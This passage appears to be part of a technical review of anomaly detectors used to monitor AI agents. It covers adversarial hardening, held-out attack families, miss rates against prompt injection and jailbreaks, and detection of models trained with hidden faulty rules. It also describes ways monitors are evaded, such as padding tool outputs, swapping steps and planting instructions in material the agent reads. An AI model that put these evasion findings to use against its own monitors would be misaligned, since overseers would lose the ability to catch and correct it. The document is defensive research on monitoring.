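A one-number example shows why artificial anomalies should resemble real ones. Suppose normal records follow a bell curve around 0, real anomalies follow one around 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the normal records and the artificial anomalies. If the artificial anomalies are centred on 10, the boundary is at 5, and the classifier misses 84% of the real anomalies, or 93% if an attacker can move each one 0.5 closer to the normal records. If they are centred on 4, the boundary is at 2, and the miss rates are 2.3%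 and 6.7%. The artificial anomalies should also be varied, because real anomalies can differ from normal records in many directions, and a boundary on one side of the normal data misses anomalies on the other.

RODEO makes its artificial anomalies with an image generator. It takes a label such as "screw", finds related words such as "nail", and adds descriptions of damage such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a normal image, and the generator removes the noise while steering the image towards one of those descriptions. A filter discards results that still look normal. A classifier then learns to separate the normal images from the artificial anomalies, while PGD alters both kinds of image during training. The anomaly score is the probability that the classifier gives to the artificial class.

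Mirzaei and colleagues compared RODEO's images with simpler substitutes on six datasets, keeping the adversarial training the same. With random noise as the artificial anomalies, the average AUROC was 0.548 without an attack and 0.071 with one. It was 0.766 and 0.365 with unrelated photographs, and 0.851 and 0.656 with RODEO's images.

COBRA, a related method introduced in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025), needs no image generator. It damages normal images in at least two ways, such as cutting, erasing, rotating, blurring or rearranging parts of them. If a separate model still classifies the result as normal, COBRA repeats the process. It then trains an encoder to give each image and its altered copy similar codes, and to give the image and its damaged version very different ones. The anomaly score depends on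 how closely a new image's code matches that of the most similar normal training image.

The next table gives the AUROC without an attack and then with an attack on both normal images and anomalies. On the small images in the first three rows, the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels for RODEO but only up to 4 for COBRA. The two can therefore be compared directly only in the industrial row, where the limit was 2 levels for both.

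| Images | RODEO | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.874, 0.702 | 0.837, 0.623 |
| Clothing | 0.956, 0.872 | 0.931, 0.896 |
| House numbers | 0.786, 0.338 | 0.893, 0.582 |
| Industrial products | 0.615, 0.149 | 0.891, 0.751 |
| Average in each method's main test | 0.837, 0.635 | 0.841, 0.658 |

PrincipaLS averaged 0.317 under attack in RODEO's main test and 0.343 in COBRA's, so both newer methods are a large improvement. Part of the gain comes from using a different kind of detector, since neither newer method is an autoencoder. The artificial anomalies also matter, since COBRA's average under attack on four collections was 0.710 with them and 0.413 without.

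COBRA's lead on industrial products may not carry over to other kinds of anomaly. Many of the real defects in the industrial collection are cuts, holes and missing parts, which resemble the damage that COBRA trains on. RODEO relies on words for what might go wrong, an approach that suits whole objects better than small flaws. Anyone making artificial attacks to train an agent monitor must also choose how to generate them, and the result will depend on how well they match real attacks.

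Some of COBRA's figures are also hard to believe. Its AUROC rose from 0.928 without an attack to 0.964 with one on digits, and from 0.607 to 0.849 on images of carpet. An attacker who knows the detector can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack should never improve detection. Either the search was pushing scores the wrong way on those images or there is an error in the results. The attack may also have been too weak elsewhere.

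More recent methods extend the idea to locating the anomaly. *PatchGuard* (2025) distorts chosen areas of the main object in an image, so it has an exact map of each artificial defect to train on. *FrameShield* (2025) does much the same with regions of normal video clips, which gives it a correct label for every frame. It reports an average improvement of nearly 53% in AUROC under attack. However, it also trains on real videos that people have labelled as containing an anomaly, which gives it an advantage over detectors trained only on normal data.

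### Recurrent detectors and discrete steps

Developers can't apply PGD directly to a sequence of tool names because an agent's steps are discrete. Industrial control systems have a similar problem, since their records mix continuous sensor readings with discrete valve and pump states, such as open or closed.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked LSTM detectors for a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution network. The detectors predicted the next state of the system, kept a running total of the prediction errors, and raised an alarm when the total grew too large. The attacker was an insider who knew everything about the LSTM.

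The attack changed each sensor reading by 1% or 10%, in whichever direction helped it. For pumps and valves it used whole steps, such as switching a pump from off to on. These switches often broke the plant's built-in safety rules. One such rule requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the water in a tank falls below a certain level. A second stage therefore tried many combinations of pump and valve settings and kept those that obeyed the rules with the fewest changes.

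The attack reduced the detectors' accuracy by about 50% on average. That figure combines misses with false alarms, because the attack was designed to cause both. Jia and colleagues then trained the detectors on altered samples, but this generally didn't help much unless the alterations were large. This is discouraging because the attack calculated the direction of its changes only once, and a search with many steps would probably have been even harder to defend against.

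Developers could run PGD on the embeddings of the steps in an agent's trace. This is easy to program and takes no more compute than it does for images. But the altered embeddings usually match no real tool or text, so the detector is trained on attacks that nobody could carry out. It may become less sensitive to small differences in wording and remain easy to fool by swapping one real step for another.

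The alternative is to substitute real steps. In a trace of 20 steps with 30 available tools, there are 580 ways to change one tool name and about 160,000 ways to change two. A program can shortlist the most promising swaps without testing them all, using the gradient of the anomaly score s with respect to a step's embedding e:

estimated change in score = ∇s · (e_new − e_old)

One pass through the network gives this estimate for all 580 single swaps. The program then runs the detector on the best few, because the estimate is unreliable for large changes.

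Substituting one action for another can change a trace's correct label, which small pixel changes rarely do to an image's. Replacing "look up the order" with "delete the order" turns a normal trace into a harmful one, and developers who train the detector to accept it as normal poison their own training data. Safer changes to normal traces include rewording a message, adding a delay or swapping the sequence of two lookups. Developers would need rules for which substitutions leave a trace harmless, much like the water plant's safety rules.

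To guard against missed attacks, they could borrow the approach of RODEO and COBRA by inserting an unrequested payment into a normal refund session, searching for padding, delays and wording that lower the anomaly score, and training the detector to keep the score high. The payment should be plausible for the task, since Mirzaei and colleagues found that anomalies very different from normal data were of little use. Padding deserves particular attention because it defeated the GRU that Abbasi and colleagues tested. Adding random padding to both harmless and attacked traces during training would stop a detector from relying on length. Randomly hiding tool names during training is similar, but involves no search for the most damaging change.

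### Two meanings of "adversarial"

A detector described as "adversarial" may not have been trained on altered inputs, because the word also describes networks that train in competition with each other, such as the adversarial autoencoder that Beggel and colleagues used on contaminated data.

USAD, a widely used detector for sensor data, consists of two autoencoders that share an encoder. The first learns to rebuild readings so well that the second treats its output as real. The second learns to rebuild real readings accurately and the first one's output poorly. This competition is meant to amplify the errors on anomalies. The training never involves searching for a small change to the input that would fool the finished detector.

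Competition between networks gives little protection against such changes. In Lo and colleagues' tests on digits, an adversarial autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.973 without an attack and 0.056 with one, almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder. Two other detectors with competing networks, ALOCC and GPND, scored 0.141 and 0.128 under attack. Training the adversarial autoencoder on altered inputs raised its score under attack to 0.427. Readers can find out which meaning of "adversarial" a paper uses by checking whether it states a limit on how far the training inputs may change. If it mentions only a "discriminator", a network that learns to tell real data from generated data, the word probably refers to competition.

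### What to check before trusting a hardened detector

A builder should first find out which records the robustness test altered. If it altered both normal and anomalous records, a single score can hide that the detector has become better at avoiding false alarms but worse at catching attacks. Results for the two kinds of record should be reported separately, each with an error rate at a fixed threshold as well as the AUROC used in the main tests of RODEO and COBRA. Hardening also changes the scores of normal records, so the old threshold no longer applies.

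The attack needs checking too. The search should consider the unaltered record along with the altered versions and keep whichever harms detection most, so that an attack can never appear to improve detection. An attacker with no limit on changes could replace the whole record with a normal one. Raising the limit should therefore eventually make the detector fail completely, and the search is broken if detection stays high.

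Testing with several attacks also helps, because the strongest one varies. Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA on ImageNet photographs with four strong attacks, and its AUROC was 0.618, 0.594, 0.570 and 0.536. The 0.570 came from PGD with 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points, so even a very long search with one method can miss a better attack. Attacks prepared on a copy of the detector are also useful. If they work better than attacks on the detector itself, gradient masking is probably the cause.

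The comparison should include the same detector without hardening, tested on both altered and unaltered records. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced COBRA's adversarial training with ordinary training, the detector's average AUROC on unaltered images rose from 0.841 to 0.907. A service that faces few skilled attackers might reasonably prefer the unhardened version.

Finally, the test should include the full range of normal behaviour. Most of the image experiments treat a single digit or type of object as normal, while an agent may handle dozens of kinds of task. When Lo and colleagues treated two digits as normal instead of one, adversarial training stopped helping. Its AUROC under attack was 0.052, compared with 0.051 for the ordinary autoencoder. PrincipaLS reached 0.412, still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

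## Measuring how often new kinds of attack are missed

Detectors are trained on normal data mainly to catch attacks that nobody foresaw, so their miss rate on new kinds of attack matters more than any other figure. This rate is hard to measure because nobody can collect future attacks. Researchers instead withhold whole kinds of existing attack from the detector until the final test.

### What to hold out

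Attacks in the same family share a technique, such as planting instructions in e-mails or scrambling a harmful request across text and image. To test a detector on a new family, developers have to keep every attack in that family out of the training data, the data for setting the threshold and any trial they use to choose between designs. Splitting the data at random doesn't work, because near-copies of the same attack end up in both the training and test data.

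When a detector learns only from normal data, the easiest leak to overlook is the choice of design. If developers try ten designs and keep the one that catches the most planted instructions, planted instructions are no longer a new kind of attack for that detector. With five families of attack, developers can run the whole procedure five times, including the choice of design, and hold out a different family each time.

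New tools and new domains (areas of work, such as banking or medicine) need separate tests, because an attack through an unfamiliar tool may raise an alarm only because the tool is unfamiliar. When the LumiMAS trip planner gained a weather tool, the detector caught every attack but also flagged 89% of normal runs. The test set therefore needs harmless sessions from the same source, with the same new tools. The cleanest comparison is to run one agent on the same task twice, with and without the planted instruction.

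Developers should fix the threshold before scoring any held-out attacks, then measure the false-alarm rate on fresh normal records. They should also separately count attacks that failed to change the agent's behaviour, since missing those does little harm.

Few published evaluations meet these conditions. Of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, six included no test on data from a second source or benchmark (a standard collection of test cases). None reported how many of the tool calls in each test used tools that appeared in the training data.

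### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a detector catches 77 of 100 novel attacks. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of a recall r measured on n attacks is:

√(r(1 − r)/n) = √(0.77 × 0.23/100) ≈ 0.042

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points here, on each side of the estimate. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85%. Halving that margin requires four times as many attacks.

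The formula breaks down when the detector misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the miss rate m that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect result:

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.03

A detector that misses none of 100 test attacks could still have a miss rate as high as about 3%. With no misses in n attacks, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss.

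Real attacks are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 attacks come from ten templates, with ten attacks each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. They carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent attacks, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to 19. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the interval from groups of related sessions instead of individual sessions.

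### A detector facing unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on new tools, new domains and a new benchmark. They trained the detectors on labelled attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors trained on normal data alone.

Their main data came from AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 computer-generated sessions in five domains. Each domain has its own tools, 103 in all. Their GRU takes as input the sequence of tool names and ten summary figures, such as the number of steps and the average length of tool outputs. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, but it caught only 68.2% in new sessions with familiar tools. Its AUROC on those sessions was 0.936, and its precision was 0.238 when 2% of sessions were attacks.

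Precision depended as much on the mix of harmless sessions as on how common attacks were. A simpler detector, logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability), flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of the harder ones that AgentDrift includes to test for false alarms. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with only hard ones.

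Holding out particular tasks made no clear difference to AUROC, because the new tasks used the same tools, but holding out a whole domain, including all its tools, lowered AUROC far more. The table gives the AUROC on each domain. "Names hidden" is a GRU trained with a random 20% of tool names replaced by "unknown". "Summary figures" is a logistic regression that receives only the ten figures and no tool names.

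| Domain | GRU, domain in training | GRU, held out | Names hidden, held out | Summary figures, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.916 | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.808 |
| Banking | 0.915 | 0.736 | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Web | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.870 | 0.896 |
| Email | 0.966 | 0.671 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| Coding | 0.944 | 0.695 | 0.811 | 0.852 |

Hiding tool names recovered roughly a third to three quarters of the lost performance, without making results worse on familiar tools. But the regression on ten summary figures still did better in every held-out domain. A recurrent network's advantage on familiar data can therefore disappear when the tools change.

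The GRU failed largely because of how it represents tools. It gives every unfamiliar tool the same "unknown" entry, but this entry never appeared in training, so the network never learned how to interpret it and gave high scores to harmless sessions with new tools. Masking all the tool names in the ordinary test set raised the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 74%. For the version trained with masked names, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

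Better inputs don't fully solve the threshold problem. The researchers also rebuilt DriftNet's design, which takes each step as text input and so has some information about a tool that wasn't in its training data. Its AUROC on the held-out banking domain was 0.917, but at the threshold from training it caught only 34.5% of the attacks. In the web domain, its false-alarm rate rose from about 0.1% to 10.6%. The scores still ranked sessions well, but they had all shifted relative to the threshold.

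A company could try to correct such a shift by resetting the threshold using recent unlabelled sessions. The researchers did this with 200 sessions from each new domain, choosing the threshold that restored the original alarm rate. If 2% of the sessions were attacks, the GRU would then catch only 12–27% of those attacks. Resetting the threshold can make the number of alarms manageable again, but it can't improve how well the model ranks attacks above normal sessions.

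### A detector facing a different benchmark

The results were even worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recordings of five commercial language models working as agents. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. The GRU trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.513, which is no better than guessing, and the other detectors trained on it scored between 0.473 and 0.520.

When the researchers trained the same GRU on part of AgentDojo and tested it on different user tasks, its AUROC was 0.840. This shows that AgentDojo contains usable evidence, so a lack of evidence would not explain a poor result when AgentDojo is new to the GRU.

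A classifier based on word frequencies did well on both benchmarks separately by learning how the researchers generated the data, without learning much about hijacking. It had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift's training data, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one.

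AlignmentCheck, the language-model judge, was not trained on either benchmark and did much better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it missed 12% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31% of the harmless sessions on AgentDrift, so its false-alarm rate also differed between the benchmarks. The AgentDojo result may overstate its performance, because its developers had evaluated their instructions on that benchmark.

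The GRU's reliance on short tool outputs as a sign of attack was another shortcut. Padding the outputs cut its recall to zero in a test of scores alone, and also cut the rebuilt DriftNet's recall from 80% to 53%. In AgentDojo, hijacked sessions tend to have slightly longer outputs than harmless ones, so padding would not help an attacker in the same way.

Detectors trained only on normal data probably share some of these problems. Any recurrent network that reads tool names from a fixed list has an untrained entry for new names, and a threshold set in one domain may not suit another. The padding result is less likely to apply, because a network trained without attacks can't have learned that attacked sessions contain short outputs. Padding might raise or lower its anomaly score. The word-frequency classifier's shortcut takes a different form in these detectors, which can learn the style of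 their normal data and then flag anything from another source.

The experiment has limits. No two domains in AgentDrift share a tool, which is more extreme than most real changes, and one language model produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions. The two benchmarks also differ in many ways, so the researchers can't tell which difference caused the failure. Finally, the experiment held out domains rather than attack techniques, so the GRU had already learned from similar hijacks in other domains, which should have made its task easier.

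### Faulty reasoning inside "quirky" models

Johnston and colleagues tested under conditions closer to those of a detector trained only on normal behaviour, because in their main setting the faulty behaviour first appeared in the test. Their models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered correctly when the name was "Alice-like" and followed a faulty rule when it was "Bob-like".

An earlier version of this test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type and gave the detectors trusted examples with only four of the Alice-like names. They then tested the detectors on the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, with harder questions than any in the trusted set. With Mistral, detection became harder or stayed about the same on every task but one, which suggests that the earlier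 test partly measured whether detectors could recognise a name.

Of the many detectors they tried, some measured distance from normal activations, either directly or after a sparse autoencoder had expanded them. Others estimated how the model's answer would change if average values replaced parts of its activations. Another used a classifier trained on common misconceptions, and another checked whether rephrasing the question changed the answer. None was a recurrent network or an autoencoder that scores by reconstruction error.

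The table gives the AUROC for three of the better detectors, first on Mistral and then on Llama. All three use the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a record is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. One applies it to the activations, another to the estimated effects on the answer, and the third to the estimated effects on a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the activations.

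| Task | Activations | Effects on answer | Effects on probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.981, 0.982 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| City populations | 0.987, 0.581 | 0.909, 0.479 | 0.978, 0.484 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846, 0.583 | 0.853, 0.537 | 0.941, 0.528 |
| Whether one statement implies another | 0.513, 0.558 | 0.957, 0.553 | 0.887, 0.541 |
| Tone of a text | 0.658, 0.488 | 0.432, 0.659 | 0.409, 0.741 |
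| Science questions | 0.619, 0.572 | 0.642, 0.410 | 0.457, 0.362 |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks. With Mistral, the detector based on effects on the answer was the best of the three at spotting faulty judgements about implication (0.957). On tone, it scored 0.432, which is worse than guessing.

Some of the low scores have other explanations. Llama did not properly learn the faulty behaviour for hemispheres, implication or science questions, so the detectors had little to find. It did learn the behaviour for populations and tone, but detection was still poor there. The answers to the science questions were also split by difficulty, with more than 99% of the easy ones "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones "false", so even the normal test questions differed sharply from the trusted examples.

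Running several of these detectors together may add less protection than it seems. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to fail in the same cases. The correlation with an effect-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues report AUROC but no thresholds, so their experiment gives no miss rates. The highest average AUROC in the main setting was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would miss about 57% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 81% at 1%. Such a detector could help to choose sessions for occasional review, but would work poorly as an alarm.

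### A normal-only detector tested on many kinds of failure

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed MTK) is a more recent paper that gives miss rates for more than twenty kinds of attack and failure. Its method turns each session into a graph whose points are steps and whose links show the order of steps, the flow of data and handoffs between agents. Two networks turn the graph into a code, and the anomaly score is the code's squared distance to the nearest of 150 clusters of normal codes.

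The training sessions were all harmless, but the networks also learned from copies that had been deliberately damaged, with changes such as adding extra loops or taking a step's input from the wrong source. The researchers based this damage on properties that known failures tend to violate, so the test anomalies were at least partly foreseen. The method is closer to RODEO and COBRA, which use artificial anomalies, than to an autoencoder trained only on normal data.

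Skynet's threshold is set from its scores on normal training data. On 562 new normal sessions, it raised about 5 false alarms, a rate of 0.89%. It caught all 311 anomalies in two benchmarks, but only 83% of the 497 in a third, ATBench. The table shows results for six of ATBench's eight categories, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published counts and recall.

| Kind of anomaly | Cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
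|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |
| Instructions planted in the user's request | 39 | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| Instructions planted in a tool's description | 52 | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| Jailbreak | 61 | 9 | 15% | 8–26% |
| Agent's own failure, no attacker | 135 | 33 | 24% | 18–32% |
| Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 77 | 20 | 26% | 17–37% |

The highest miss rate was for instructions planted in material the agent reads, which is the main threat to an agent that handles strangers' e-mail. Zhang and colleagues explain that sessions with these attacks, like the agent's own failures, closely resemble normal ones. Skynet's perfect recall on a few categories in another benchmark is almost meaningless, because those categories contained only one or two cases.

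The main weakness is that the normal sessions and the anomalies came from different collections. Skynet may have flagged some anomalies because a different team recorded them, with different agents and tasks. It can't have relied on those differences alone, because it classified 17% of ATBench as normal. Measuring how much they contributed would require harmless sessions from the same three benchmarks.

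The results also varied between training runs. A second run of the full system on the same data missed 5% of anomalies, compared with 11% in the main test. A confidence interval based only on the 808 anomalies would be about 2 points either way and would badly understate the uncertainty. Developers should train the detector several times and report the spread in miss rates.

### Miss rates side by side

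The next table lists the miss rates from studies that set a threshold. Ranges in brackets show how the result varied between kinds of failure or collections of anomalies. The graph autoencoder, which scores sessions by reconstruction error, is one of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared with Skynet.

| Study and detector | What was new | How the threshold was set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
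|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues, variational autoencoder | Bad weather and darkness | Formula fitted to normal errors | 23% | 11.9% |
| Stocco and colleagues, LSTM | Bad weather and darkness | Formula fitted to normal errors | 90% | 0.7% |
| Solomon and colleagues, combined autoencoder | Failures absent from network training | Best F1 on labelled failures of the same type | 23% (6–39%) | 27% (6–65%) |
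| *Trajectory Guard*, GRU autoencoder | Anomalies from two outside collections | Best F1 on synthetic anomalies | 14% and 8% | Unknown |
| Liang and colleagues, autoencoder | Six jailbreak methods | To give 1% false alarms on safe questions | 24–51%, by model (0–100%) | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Skynet | Real attacks and failures | Percentile of normal scores | 11% (0–17%) | 0.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, graph autoencoder | Real attacks and failures | Rule meant to balance errors | 13% (1–16%) | 2.1% |
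| Abbasi and colleagues, GRU | New sessions, familiar attacks and tools | To catch 80% of training attacks | 32% | 4.5% |

The detectors in the table can't be ranked by miss rate alone. Two detectors missed 23%, but one predicted car crashes, while the other monitored agents and had more than twice the false-alarm rate. *Trajectory Guard* has some of the lowest miss rates and, with 3,802 attacks in one collection, one of the narrowest margins of error, but those figures mean little without a false-alarm rate.

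### Why there is no single miss rate

A miss rate is misleading without its false-alarm rate, because the same detector can miss very different shares of the same attack at different thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the jailbreak detector of Liang and colleagues missed every MML attack on all three models. At a looser threshold, set at the 90th percentile of scores on separate safe questions, its F1 score on MML with LLaVA was 0.955, which means it caught at least 91% of the attacks.

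The miss rate depends just as much on the mix of attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested Guardian, a detector for groups of cooperating agents, at a false-alarm rate of 0.18%. It missed none of the 311 anomalies in the first two benchmarks and 82% of those in ATBench. Combining all the anomalies gives a miss rate of about 50%, but that figure mostly reflects how many anomalies came from each benchmark.

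A live service has the same problem. Its overall miss rate is an average over the kinds of attack it faces:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of attacks of kind k) × (miss rate for kind k)

For the six kinds of anomaly in the Skynet table, the average miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 26%, depending on each kind's share of the attacks. Nobody knows those shares in advance, and they would change if attackers discovered which kind got through. An attacker who keeps using whatever works pushes the average towards 26%, even without altering an attack to fool the detector.

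A held-out attack family is also only a stand-in for a future attack. Researchers already know the technique and chose to include it, while an unforeseen attack might look much more or much less like normal behaviour. The 95% intervals cover only chance variation among attacks like those tested, so they can't account for this difference.

A result is more useful when it is reported with its test conditions. For example, Skynet missed 20 of 77 attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read, and it raised about 5 false alarms on 562 normal sessions from a different source. A company could repeat that test on its own agent, with its own normal sessions, to see whether the result holds there.
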